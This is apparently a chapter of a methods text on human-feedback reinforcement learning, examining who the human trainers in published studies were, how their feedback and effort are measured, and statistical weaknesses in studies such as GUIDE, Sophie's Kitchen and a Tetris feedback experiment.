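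Even two forms of the same feedback can rank differently depending on how effort is measured. In simulations for *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an algorithm chose either pairs or groups of clips for a simulated trainer to compare. One comparison of groups yields several preference labels, so with 400 comparisons each, groups gave a higher average score than pairs, though the difference was not significant. When the researchers limited both methods to the same number of labels, groups did significantly worse (p = 0.035).

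## Who are the trainers, and how much do results depend on them?

Random assignment can make a comparison between two training methods fair for the people who took part, but whether the result holds for anyone else depends on who those people were. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) observed in *GUIDE* that most earlier studies of live human feedback had fewer than ten trainers, often including the algorithm's designers.

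| Trainers | What a good result can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers | The method can work for someone who understands it | How well it works for anyone else |
| Laboratory colleagues | Someone other than the designer can use it | How people who know little about AI would do |
| Students | Novices can use it under supervision | How older people, or people less used to computers, would do |
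| Crowd workers | Many strangers can use it at home | How people would behave if nobody paid them per task |
| Domain experts | What the agent can learn from someone who knows the task well | Whether ordinary users give good enough feedback |
| Intended users | It works for the people it is meant for | Whether it would work for a different group |

Whether researchers learn more from a failure or a success depends on who trained the agent. If the designer of an algorithm cannot train a good agent with it, a stranger probably can't either. But the designer's success, as with the five behaviours that one researcher taught the robot Nexi, may depend on knowledge that nobody else has. When the intended users train the agent, success is the result the designer hoped for, while failure could come from the algorithm, the interface or too little practice.

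A trainer can be an expert in the learning algorithm or in the task. The ten practitioners who taught the hopping robot in the previous section knew how reinforcement learning works, which helps a trainer predict how feedback will change the agent. A physiotherapist would know more about how a body should move and perhaps nothing about the algorithm. A study with only practitioners can't separate the effects of these two kinds of knowledge.

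### Crowd workers

Researchers can use Amazon Mechanical Turk to recruit many people with no connection to the laboratory. Suhr and Artzi (2022) used it in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* to train an agent in a game where two players collect matching sets of cards. A person typed instructions and pressed a positive or negative button while watching the agent try to carry them out. After each round of games, Suhr and Artzi retrained the agent on all the feedback so far.

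The researchers recruited workers from mainly English-speaking places and qualified 108 of them through a tutorial and a quiz. Of these, 65 showed in their early games that they understood the task and became "expert" workers with higher pay. The agent started from a policy learned from human demonstrations, and the share of instructions it carried out correctly rose by 15.4 percentage points over 11 rounds.

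Some of that rise could have come from workers adapting to the agent. Workers who play for weeks learn which instructions the agent follows well, so even an agent that never changed might seem to improve. To estimate this effect, Suhr and Artzi measured the first and last policies again afterwards. Adaptation explained only part of the rise, and the agent itself had also improved.

The result applies to workers who passed the quiz, and a random group of Mechanical Turk users might have done worse. The researchers also chose the judges of accuracy from the expert workers, so the agent's trainers and judges came from the same pool. If those workers shared an unusual idea of what an instruction meant, the agent could have learned it and still been judged fully accurate.

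Crowd workers are also useful for testing claims about how people give feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues recruited participants on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog and had them rate its behaviour on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. Researchers who already expected ratings to depend on the dog's earlier behaviour would have been poor participants, because that expectation could have influenced their own ratings.

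How hard crowd workers try can depend on their pay. *Mastering the Dungeon* (2017) describes a game in which Mechanical Turk workers taught a dragon to follow commands, with a bonus available in some versions. It reproduces a forum comment from one worker who saw "zero reason to put any effort into the non bonus versions" and admitted to working much harder on the others. This is only one person's comment, but it illustrates why two groups of trainers being compared need the same incentives.

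Trainers can also contribute very unequally, which their number alone does not show. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a core group of about 30 workers who compared a chatbot's answers. Roughly half came from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The Mechanical Turk workers were paid per task instead of per hour and tended to do more work. They usually supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons each week, about four to six times as many per person as the Upwork workers. A reward model fitted to these comparisons would mostly reflect the judgement of about 15 people.

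The same people might give different feedback after different preparation. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught one group to compare clips by the total reward collected in each, and another to compare them by regret, which is roughly how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. Both groups followed their rule more closely than a control group did. Reward functions fitted to the regret group's choices led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those fitted to the control group's, but the total-reward group's choices produced comparatively poor results. A description of the trainers therefore needs to include what the researchers taught them, as well as where they came from.

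### GUIDE: fifty untrained trainers

Zhang and colleagues tested their training method, GUIDE, with 50 adults, who were each paid $20 and knew neither the algorithm nor the tasks beforehand. They call their sample the largest among related studies, although Knox and Stone had 107 trainers in their continuing grid world.

The agents played three video games and learned directly from the images on screen. In Bowling, an agent chose where to release the ball and when and how to steer it. In Find Treasure, it searched a maze that became visible only as it explored, and in Hide-and-Seek it chased a character that fled on sight. Episodes of the two maze games lasted at most 15 seconds. An agent lost one point per step and gained ten for finding the treasure or catching the other character.

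Trainers gave feedback by moving the mouse up and down a scale, with no need to press anything. The agent read the scale at every decision and added the trainer's value to the game's own reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{human}} + r_t^{\text{game}}$$

Unlike a TAMER agent, a GUIDE agent also learns from task reward. While the trainer gave feedback, a neural network learned to predict it. After ten minutes the trainer stopped, and the network supplied the feedback for another ten. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), which reused the data, reports five minutes of human feedback for Bowling.

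Zhang and colleagues regularly saved a copy of the policy and tested it under conditions the agent had not met in training. In the two maze games, they tested it on 100 episodes every two minutes. In Bowling, they tested it every minute on a single game of ten rolls, which is a much noisier measure.

In Bowling, GUIDE did only slightly better than DDPG, the reinforcement learning algorithm it builds on, when DDPG was trained on the game's reward alone. In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was "up to 30 percent higher" than DDPG's. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. Points seem likelier, because they give GUIDE's lead over an enhanced Deep TAMER as 50 "percent" in one sentence and, for the average of all 50 trainers, as up to 40 "points" in another. They also don't specify whether the 30 percent figure covers all 50 trainers or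 only the 15 with the best cognitive test scores. For all 50, they describe the lead over DDPG only as a large margin.

GUIDE also matched its reinforcement learning baselines in half the training time, although the baselines needed none of the trainer's time.

The comparison with Deep TAMER is harder to interpret. GUIDE learned from continuous feedback and the game's reward, while Deep TAMER learned only from positive and negative presses, so either difference could explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues also do not say whether the same people trained both kinds of agent, or in what order, which matters for the reasons given in the previous section.

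People may have helped partly by encouraging the agents to explore. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE agents uncovered the treasure maze faster than DDPG agents did, but the difference disappeared as training continued. This analysis included only agents trained by the 15 people with the highest test scores, so a typical trainer may not have the same effect.

### Do better test scores mean better agents?

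Before training any agents, each person took six short tests:

| Test | What the person had to do |
|---|---|
| Eye alignment | Line up a ball with a target on the other side of the screen |
| Reflex | Click as soon as the screen turned from yellow to green |
| Theory of behaviour | Predict where a moving ball would be one second later |
| Mental rotation | Find the one shape of three that no rotation could match to a target |
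| Mental fitting | Find the piece that fitted the target |
| Spatial mapping | Identify a maze from a video of an agent moving through it |

Zhang and colleagues picked out the 15 trainers with the highest test scores. Their agents did better than the average agent of all 50 trainers, and came closer to agents trained on a detailed reward that a programmer had written. A lucky training run could not put anyone in this group, because it was chosen by test scores, but one could have put someone among Knox and Stone's best trainers in Mountain Car.

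The 15 people are also among the 50, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. If $\bar J_{15}$, $\bar J_{35}$ and $\bar J_{50}$ are the average scores for the top 15, the other 35 and everyone, then

$$\bar J_{15} - \bar J_{50} = 0.7\,(\bar J_{15} - \bar J_{35})$$

A 7-point lead over the whole group would therefore mean a 10-point lead over the other trainers.

Zhang and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 7.522 between people's rank on the tests and their agents' performance, with a p-value of 0.001. A Pearson correlation must lie between −1 and 1, so the figure is impossible. The obvious guess is a misplaced decimal point, but 0.7522 does not fit the p-value. The usual test of a correlation *r* in a sample of *n* people uses

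$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

With *n* = 50, a correlation of 0.7522 gives *t* ≈ 7.9 and a p-value far below one in a million. A p-value of exactly 0.001 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.45. But the reported p-value could be wrong or could mean "below 0.001", so it isn't safe to replace either reported figure with the one calculated here. *Pref-GUIDE* repeats that the correlation is strong without giving a corrected value.

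*CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024), from the same laboratory, also supports a link. Fifty people took the same six tests and trained the enhanced Deep TAMER. The top 15 again trained better agents than the whole group did on average, most clearly in Find Treasure. People who did better at predicting the ball, rotating shapes and fitting pieces tended to train better Find Treasure agents, and people with quicker reflexes trained better Hide-and-Seek agents.

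*CREW* reports eight significant results among about two dozen combinations of test and game, including totals, where roughly one would be expected by chance. These results overlap, since the total score across games includes the Find Treasure score, but chance alone is unlikely to explain all of them. *CREW* gives only the direction and significance of each link in its main analysis, and its researchers decline to draw a general conclusion.

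Even if there is a link, spatial ability may not be what makes someone a better trainer. Neither study reports the trainers' ages or how often they played video games, and either could affect both test scores and training. The algorithm might also work better for people with certain reaction times. GUIDE assumes a fixed delay between an event and the trainer's reaction, two seconds in Bowling and one second in the other games. Zhang and colleagues chose these values by trying the system on themselves, then used them for everyone. If a trainer takes longer to react, the agent links their feedback to the wrong moment, even if their judgement is good. Measuring each person's delay would show how much this matters.

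Ji and Chen's follow-up shows that the choice of trainers can change which method does better. They replaced GUIDE's prediction of feedback values with a reward model trained on comparisons between moments within the same five seconds. The model learned to score a moment higher if the trainer had rated it higher, and to treat moments with almost equal ratings as tied. This method did better than GUIDE in all three games with the top 15 trainers, but slightly worse in Find Treasure with all 50.

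The researchers then had the reward models of all 50 people vote on each comparison and trained a new model on the result. Agents trained this way did about equally well whether the researchers looked at the top 15 people or at everyone. In the maze games, these agents beat those trained on the programmer's detailed reward. If all 50 models voted in both cases, as the description of the method suggests, the groups differed little partly because every agent learned from the same pooled judgement.

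Ji and Chen also counted how often each group's models voted with the winning side. The top 15 and bottom 15 trainers each made up 30% of all trainers. The top 15's models cast 30–31% of the winning votes, and the bottom 15's cast 29–30%. If the top group's models had voted with the majority 80% of the time, the middle group's 65% and the bottom group's 50%, their shares of the winning votes would have been about 37%, 40% and 23%. Feedback from people with low test scores therefore seems to have largely agreed with everyone else's once a model had smoothed it.

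### Milestone plots

An average doesn't reveal whether a method works fairly well for everyone or very well for some and badly for the rest. Zhang and colleagues therefore also drew milestone plots, which show the share of trainers whose agents have reached each level of performance by a given time. With *N* trainers, and $J_i(t)$ for the score of trainer *i*'s agent at time *t*, the height of the curve at milestone *m* is

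$$S_t(m) = \frac{\text{number of trainers with } J_i(t) \ge m}{N}$$

Suppose ten people use method X and all their agents succeed 60% of the time. Another ten use method Y, and five of their agents succeed 95% of the time and five 25%. Both methods average 60%. All of the trainers using X reach a milestone of 50%, but only half of those using Y do. At a milestone of 80%, half of the trainers using Y still reach it and none of those using X do. A company whose customers each train their own robot would probably prefer X, while a laboratory that needs only its best agent would prefer Y. The plot would also have shown the two clusters of scores in the 2012 Tetris experiment, with a long flat stretch between them.

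GUIDE's plots cover 2, 6, 10 and 20 minutes. In Bowling the curves for GUIDE and Deep TAMER were close, while in the two maze games more trainers reached the milestones with GUIDE. Zhang and colleagues describe this as robustness to individual differences, but a higher curve does not necessarily mean that the trainer matters less. For success rates, the area under the curve is simply the average:

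$$\int_0^1 S_t(m)\,dm = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N J_i(t)$$

If every agent improved by 20 points, the curve would move to the right, but the best and worst trainers' agents would be as far apart as before. A method that depends less on the trainer would have a steeper curve, because most agents would reach similar scores. Researchers who want to claim robustness should therefore report the spread between agents, such as the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles, as well as the curve's height.

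Some of that spread comes from chance rather than from the trainers. Two agents can learn differently from equally good feedback because of random events in training, and the test adds noise. If an agent truly succeeds half the time, its measured success rate in a test of 100 episodes will have a standard error of 5 percentage points. Training 50 agents without human trainers, each with a different random seed, and adding their curve to the plot would show how much variation to expect from chance.

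The plots also do not show how individual agents change over time. If 40% of agents are above a milestone at both six and ten minutes, they may not be the same agents, since some may have fallen below it while others rose above it.

### Who trains the robots?

Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked at the participants in published robot studies. A scoping review maps the research on a topic without combining the results into a single estimate. They searched the academic database Scopus for journal articles and conference papers from 2020 to 2025 that mentioned robots, human feedback or preferences, and reinforcement or preference learning. The search found 199 records, and 20 remained after two reviewers independently screened each one.

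To qualify, a study had to meet five criteria. The robot had to learn a specific task, such as navigation or handling objects. People had to take part in its learning, beyond helping to design the algorithm, and the robot had to use data from them as feedback. The experiments needed real participants, so studies with only simulated feedback were excluded. Finally, the researchers had to measure how the robot and the people affected each other.

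Coroiu and colleagues describe ten of the 20 studies as pilots with fewer than 25 participants and five as larger. They don't classify the other five, so we know only that at least half of the studies were small. Their more serious criticism is that participants in the larger studies did not represent the people who would eventually use the robots. Seven of the 20 studies concerned assistance or care. If a robot is meant to help people with limited movement, for instance, a hundred healthy students may agree on a comfortable speed that is too fast for its intended users. Recruiting another hundred students would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

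The review's inclusion rules limit what we can conclude from it about the field as a whole. The fifth rule excludes studies that report only how well the robot performed, as many papers on new algorithms do. Researchers who also measure the effects on people are probably more likely to recruit a reasonable number of them, so the excluded studies may have even smaller samples. The review also cannot show how common simulated trainers are, because it excludes studies that relied entirely on them.

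Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge that their search terms may have missed studies that use other vocabulary, and that Scopus doesn't cover every publication. They recommend testing these robots in realistic settings with the people who will use them. For their own virtual-reality experiment, published with the review, they recruited 44 people from within their institute, which they justify on the grounds that the experiment was exploratory.

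## How are the trainers' feedback and effort measured?

Trainers with the same background can teach very differently. One may praise nearly everything the agent does, while another gives no feedback until the agent makes a mistake. The agent's final score depends on these habits as well as on the learning algorithm and luck, so researchers also measure the teaching. Most of the measures come from a log file that records the agent's state, its action and any feedback at each time step, along with the time of every key press.

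### Measures from a log

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Feedback rate | Steps with feedback, divided by the steps at which the trainer could have given it |
| Praise share | Positive presses, divided by all presses |
| Accuracy | Presses that agree with a reference policy, divided by all presses |
| Delay | Time from an action to the press that it prompted |
| Consistency | Chance that two presses on the same action in the same state have the same sign |
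| Persistence | Minutes or steps until the trainer stops |
| Dependence on skill | Average feedback on an action when the agent has behaved badly until then, minus the average when it has behaved well |

Suppose a Mountain Car trainer watches 200 steps and presses a key on 40 of them, 28 times to approve and 12 to disapprove. The feedback rate is 20% and the praise share is 70%. Accuracy is measured against a reference policy, which here is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. Suppose 20 of the 40 actions followed that policy. If the trainer approved 18 of those and disapproved 10 of the other 20, then 28 of the 40 judgments were correct and the accuracy is 70%.

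This trainer is lenient, because they approved half of the bad actions. But a trainer who correctly judged 28 good actions and 12 bad ones would have the same praise share. So a high praise share is evidence of bias only if researchers also know how often the agent deserved praise.

Consistency needs a similar check. If an action in some state has drawn *k* approvals and *m* disapprovals, the chance that two of those presses agree is

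$$\frac{k(k-1)+m(m-1)}{(k+m)(k+m-1)}$$

If a trainer approves of the same action eight times and disapproves of it twice, 64% of the pairs of judgments agree. This doesn't show that the trainer is consistent, because one who approved at random 80% of the time would average 68%. The order of the judgments also matters, because if both disapprovals came last, the trainer may have raised the standard as the agent improved.

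Delay is the hardest of these to compute, because the log doesn't record which action the trainer had in mind. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. However, *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) points out that a press may refer to one state or to a sequence of states, and no single delay is correct for a sequence. If a reference policy exists, researchers can estimate the delay by shifting the presses back in time by different amounts and seeing which shift gives the highest accuracy. They should then measure accuracy on a different part of the session, since they chose the shift that made the trainer look most accurate.

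### Praise and guidance in a virtual kitchen

All these measures assume that trainers give feedback to judge something the agent has done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested this assumption with Sophie, a simulated robot that had to learn to bake a cake in a kitchen with about 10,000 states. Sophie could turn, pick things up, put them down and use one object on another. The 18 trainers could send her a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse. They trained her for as long as they thought necessary and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the task she could then do alone. All but one succeeded in teaching her to bake the cake.

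Trainers could also click on an object while sending a reward, to show that the reward was about that object. The learning algorithm ignored this information, but Thomaz and colleagues recorded it to find out what people were trying to communicate.

If people had used these rewards purely as feedback, they would have clicked on the object Sophie had just used. For eight of the trainers, fewer than half of the object rewards were for that object. The researchers also looked at moments when Sophie faced the shelf and the bowl on it was still empty. They thought a reward could not be feedback then, because she had done nothing with the bowl that could deserve praise. Fifteen of the 18 trainers still rewarded the empty bowl or the empty baking tray. In interviews, many trainers said they had used object rewards to show Sophie what to use next.

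Sophie's algorithm credited such a reward to her last action, so a trainer who praised the bowl to suggest picking it up could be reinforcing a turn in the wrong direction. In a log, this guidance would look like inaccurate feedback. Its delay is also negative because the trainer presses before the action the feedback refers to, so shifting the record backward in time cannot align the two. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, a summary of the project, reports that an agent designed around such habits learned more quickly and effectively.

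On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Thomaz and colleagues first suspected that this was because Sophie improved, but most trainers already gave more praise than blame in the first quarter of their sessions, well before she was behaving correctly. This early imbalance is better evidence of a positive bias than the overall figure, but even a poor agent does some things right, and the researchers did not report what share of her early actions deserved praise. They suggest that trainers wanted to encourage her or gave up on punishment because she didn't visibly react to it.

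Feedback also became more frequent, although the researchers had expected trainers to tire. The ratio of rewards to actions averaged 0.77 and rose over the first three quarters of the sessions, exceeding one for some trainers. Several trainers said they had realised that their feedback was working, even without an immediate response. Sophie may also have reached more situations worth rewarding as she improved. Many people stopped using object rewards after noticing that these had no special effect.

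Other studies have found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. Researchers cannot tell why from the feedback rate alone. The trainer may be tired, for example, or may think that a competent agent no longer needs comment.

### The same step after different histories

MacGlashan and colleagues kept the action constant and varied the dog's behaviour before it. Participants trained a virtual dog to take the shortest route to a yellow square without crossing green ones, and rated every move on a scale from −50 to 50. Depending on the participant's group, the scripted dog spent the first two episodes walking straight through the green squares ("bad"), avoiding them by a detour ("alright") or taking the best route ("good"). In the third episode every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the groups' ratings of the first step.

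| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean rating of the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24.0 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18.0 |

The step received mild approval when it improved on bad behaviour and disapproval otherwise. The dependence on skill, as defined above, is 9.8 − (−10.8), or 20.6 points on a scale 100 points wide. The dogs followed a script, so the ratings could not have changed their behaviour. Fatigue cannot explain the difference between groups either, because all of them had rated two earlier episodes.

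The participants had also been told beforehand whether their dog was bad, alright or good, so the label may have contributed to the effect. The results only partly fit the theory behind COACH, which treats feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage over the agent's current policy. If a dog always takes the detour, the detour's advantage is zero, so the rating should be near zero, but the mean was −18.3. People seem to have punished the dog for failing to improve, which the advantage does not capture.

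This dependence complicates measuring accuracy. A trainer who sensibly approves of the detour early and disapproves of it later will score badly on consistency and on accuracy against a fixed reference policy.

### Judging an action or suggesting one

An interface can let people guide the agent if they want to. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared evaluative and informative advice in Mountain Car. Ten students gave evaluative advice by pressing one key to agree with the car's last action and another to disagree. Ten others gave informative advice by telling the car to accelerate left or right, and the car always followed this advice. None of the participants had experience with machine learning, and the researchers explained the best strategy to everyone first. Trainers had half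 a second to respond at each step, and the session ended when they were satisfied or tired of it.

Bignold and colleagues found that the informative group gave advice at more than twice as many steps. Because that count depends on session length, they also divided it by the number of opportunities to give advice. The resulting feedback rate was almost twice as high in the informative group, as was accuracy, which they measured against the known best policy.

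They called all three differences statistically significant, but they had set the threshold at 0.1146 instead of the usual 0.05. This is exactly the p-value of one of their questionnaire results, so they seem to have chosen the threshold after seeing the data. At 0.05, the differences in accuracy (*t* = 14.6) and number of steps (p = 0.037) are still significant, but the difference in rate (p = 0.11) is not.

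Bignold and colleagues suspect that timing explains much of the gap in accuracy, and a rough calculation supports them. Take an untrained car that picks at random among its three actions, one of which is right. The trainer judges every action correctly, but each press arrives one step late and counts as a verdict on the next action. It will be correct if both actions were right or both were wrong, which has a probability of

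$$\left(\tfrac13\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac23\right)^2 = \tfrac59 \approx 56\%$$

An instruction to accelerate left that arrives one step late is still correct unless the car has just turned round. Consistent with this, the informative group's errors were concentrated in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, while the evaluative group's errors had no obvious pattern. The low accuracy of evaluative advice may therefore be due more to the interface than to people's judgement, and a slower car or a correction for delay might remove much of the difference in accuracy between the groups.

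The two groups also watched different behaviour. A car that follows good instructions soon goes faster and visits more states, so each group's accuracy is averaged over a different set of situations. To examine this, Bignold and colleagues mapped availability, the number of times a trainer gave advice in a state divided by the number of times the car visited that state. Availability was highest in the states that a car reaches once it has learned to swing properly, which a single feedback rate for the whole session would not have shown.

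In the evaluative group, 66.22% of the advice was positive, close to the figure from Sophie's kitchen. Individual shares ranged from 57.14% to 100%. Across both groups, trainers gave advice on an average of only 9.15 steps, so each person's share is based on few presses. For example, four approvals out of seven would give 57.14%.

### Does a cute robot get more praise?

The agent's appearance could also affect the balance of praise and blame. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm that had to pick up and move a soft toy. A tablet on the robot displayed either a cute face, with large eyes set low, or a control face, with smaller eyes set higher. Each person judged four recordings for each face, two successes and two failures, by pressing "p" or "n" as often as they liked.

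The faces worked as intended, with people rating the cute face 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness and the control face 2.79. On average, they gave the cute robot 2.65 times as much praise as blame, compared with 1.71 times for the control robot. This difference was not significant (p = 0.061), even in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction and so halves the p-value. Eggers and colleagues present it as a trend worth following up.

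Because the robot's quality is fixed, the praise cannot be a response to improvement. But no robot learned from this feedback, so the study cannot show whether extra praise for a cute robot would make the robot learn worse.

The average ratio is also a poor summary of the balance between praise and blame. If one person gives nine praises and one blame, and another gives one praise and nine blames, their ratios are 9 and 0.11, which average about 4.6, even though the two people together praised and blamed equally. Someone who never uses the negative key has no finite ratio. Praise as a share of all feedback avoids both problems, and in this example it averages 50%.

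Eggers and colleagues also tried a version of TAMER that randomly turns some praise into blame when the trainer seems too generous. This version estimates generosity by comparing the feedback with the task's own reward, so it would not help on tasks for which nobody can write such a reward.

### More feedback without better teaching

An online experiment from 2015 shows that a high feedback rate is not a reliable sign of a good trainer, even though more feedback gives the agent more to learn from. Fifty-one people, aged 19 to 63 and recruited in more than ten countries, trained TAMER agents to play Tetris whenever they liked over seven days. Sixteen saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of the lines their agent had cleared in each game. The remaining 19 instead saw a chart of how uncertain the agent was about each move, alongside the game.

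The researchers defined uncertainty by the distance between the current board and the three most similar boards on which the trainer had already given feedback:

$$U = 0.55\,d_1 + 0.30\,d_2 + 0.15\,d_3$$

Here $d_1$ is the distance to the nearest such board. The formula does not depend on whether the feedback was positive or negative, or on whether it was right, so a trainer could shrink the bar by pressing either key.

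| | No chart | Performance chart | Uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | – | 2.2 times more | 1.3 times more |
| Pieces placed during training | – | 5.7 times more | 2.7 times more |
| Presses | – | 1.7 times more | 3.9 times more |
| Lines per game after training | 926.5 | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Both charts kept people training for longer and led them to press more, although the increase in pieces with the uncertainty chart was not quite significant (p = 0.076). People with the uncertainty chart gave by far the most feedback, yet their agents cleared the fewest lines when the researchers froze the policies and tested them over 20 games. The agents trained with the performance chart performed best. People with the performance chart pressed less often per piece than people without a chart, since their presses increased much less than their number of pieces.

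Neither the group shown the performance chart nor the group shown the uncertainty chart differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24), so the data do not establish the researchers' conclusion that the first chart improved the agents and the second made them worse. The first p-value implies a standard error of about 500 lines, so the true effect of the performance chart could plausibly be anywhere from 700 lines worse to 1,350 lines better. The experiment does show that a large increase in feedback brought no detectable improvement. Someone who measured only the number of presses would have picked the uncertainty chart as the better interface.

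The researchers suspected that the extra feedback helped so little because people pressed keys to shrink the bar even when they had no opinion of the move. To test this, they added random presses to some of the steps without feedback in the control group's logs, then trained new agents on the altered logs. With random presses on 25% of those steps, the new agents' final scores and average uncertainty came close to those of the uncertainty group. Later in training, 50% matched the uncertainty better. Random pressing is therefore enough to produce the pattern, though other kinds of poor feedback might produce it too.

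Researchers still measure trainers' feedback mostly by counting it. Among the 20 robot studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed, eight recorded how many pieces of feedback people gave, two checked whether the feedback was correct, and one looked at its timing.

### Letting people choose when to respond

An interface that prompts trainers for feedback at set intervals will collect more of it than one that waits for them to offer it. Coroiu and colleagues tested how prompting affects the content of the feedback in the virtual-reality experiment that accompanies their review. Participants sorted crates by colour in a simulated workshop for up to 15 minutes, while a humanoid robot brought the crates and took them away. They used thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a pop-up window to rate whether the robot had kept "sufficient distance to other actors". One group of 23 people opened the window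 whenever they wanted, while for the other group of 21 it appeared at every third crate the robot carried to the conveyor belt.

The robots did not learn during the experiment. The game engine steered them all by fixed rules, and a safety stop halted them when they came within a metre of anyone. So, as with the scripted robot arm described earlier, the experiment cannot show which group's feedback would have taught a robot more.

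People prompted by the system gave feedback 9.22 times on average, compared with 5.24 times for those who chose when to respond. Praise made up 93% of the prompted group's feedback and 78% of the other group's. After the session, everyone completed a questionnaire on how safe they had felt. Feedback was more closely related to perceived safety among people who chose when to respond, with an estimated difference between the groups of 1.0 (95% interval 0.13 to 1.9).

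Coroiu and colleagues also computed a physical measure of threat, the inverse of the time to collision. A robot two metres away and closing at one metre per second would collide in two seconds, so its threat score is 0.5. They used the highest score in the five seconds before each response. People who chose when to respond seemed to give answers that reflected threats to themselves slightly better, but the interval for that difference just included zero.

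One explanation is that people who feel uneasy respond at once if they can, whereas a scheduled prompt often arrives when nothing is wrong. That was likely in this experiment because the prompt coincided with a finished delivery, as Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge. This timing also left little to analyse, since 93% of answers were positive and no questionnaire score can correlate strongly with answers that hardly vary. Prompts at random moments, or straight after a close pass, would be a fairer test of asking people for feedback.

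Forty-eight people completed the session, and the researchers excluded four who had given no feedback. These exclusions also matter here because giving no feedback was a legitimate response in the group that could choose, and perhaps a sign that someone felt perfectly safe. If all four came from that group, including them would lower its average from 5.24 answers to about 4.5.

### What training costs the trainer

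Minutes and labels are the simplest measures of trainers' effort to record, but a minute is not always equally demanding. TAMER trainers have to watch the agent throughout. The people sorting crates had other work to do, and giving feedback took only the seconds they spent in the pop-up window and whatever time they needed to pick up their task again. A count of labels doesn't include the time spent watching or the interruption to other work.

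Researchers usually measure trainers' mental workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. Many studies average the six into a score from 0 to 100, which can hide what matters most for a trainer. Someone who rates frustration at 80 and everything else at 20 scores 30, the same as someone who rates everything at 30, but the first person is much more likely to quit.

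The System Usability Scale asks how easy and pleasant a system is to use. It has ten statements, which people answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so with $x_i$ for the answer to statement *i*, the score is

$$2.5\left[\sum_{i\ \text{odd}}(x_i-1)+\sum_{i\ \text{even}}(5-x_i)\right]$$

Scores on the System Usability Scale run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages. Someone who strongly agrees with all ten statements scores 50 and probably hasn't read them.

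In Coroiu and colleagues' review, five of the 20 studies measured satisfaction, typically with this scale, and five measured mental workload, typically with NASA-TLX. One measured trust, and one measured perceived safety. Since the review included only studies that had measured some effect on people, these counts probably overstate how common such measurements are in the field.

In their own experiment, Coroiu and colleagues found no clear difference in workload between the two groups, and concluded that prompting people yields more data without additional effort. That conclusion is too strong, because the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.78 to 0.48 on a normalised scale. If the unit is a standard deviation, as seems likely, prompting could have made the work moderately harder or considerably easier without the experiment detecting it. Sessions also lasted at most 15 minutes, which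 is a weak test of how people would feel about the prompts after a working day. Bignold and colleagues cite earlier research in which a learning agent's stream of questions bored and frustrated people, and some reported losing track of what they were teaching.

Questionnaires and interviews can reveal why a trainer gave feedback, which a log doesn't record. Without the interviews in the kitchen study, Thomaz and colleagues could only have guessed what the strange pattern of clicks on empty bowls meant. Self-reports can also support what a log shows. Bignold's informative group was more confident in its accuracy than the evaluative group, and the log confirmed that it was more accurate.

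Ratings mislead most easily when the same question means different things to two groups. Bignold and colleagues asked trainers how well the agent had followed their advice, and the informative group gave higher scores. But the informative agent was programmed to carry out every instruction immediately, while the evaluative agent could only add the trainer's evaluation to its reward and perhaps act differently later. The scores reflect this difference in design and don't show that either group had a more pleasant or more effective experience.

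Trainers' satisfaction with their own effort can be just as uninformative. Most trainers in both of Bignold's groups were content with how much they had interacted with the agent, although one group had given advice at twice as many steps as the other. The trainers had no other session to compare theirs with. A within-subject study would give them one, but each person's second rating would then depend partly on the first.

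A good result can also bias trainers' other answers. People whose robot worked may remember the interface as easier and the session as less tiring, so higher usability scores for one algorithm could reflect only that it learned better. Researchers can reduce this bias by asking about workload before they reveal the final test, or by having both groups use their interfaces with the same scripted agent.

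Trainers' trust should also be compared with the agent's actual performance, because high trust is good only if it is warranted. Researchers can ask trainers to predict how many of a robot's next 20 attempts will succeed, rather than how much they trust it, and then run those attempts. A trainer who predicts 18 successes and sees 11 has overestimated the robot's success rate by 35 percentage points, and will probably have stopped teaching it too soon.

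## Can simulated trainers stand in for people?

Human trainers get tired, cost money and carry what they learned in one session into the next. Many researchers therefore use a simulated trainer, a program that gives the feedback in a person's place. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite a review of algorithms that learn from preferences, covering 2012 to 2024. Researchers had tested fewer than half of them on people other than themselves.

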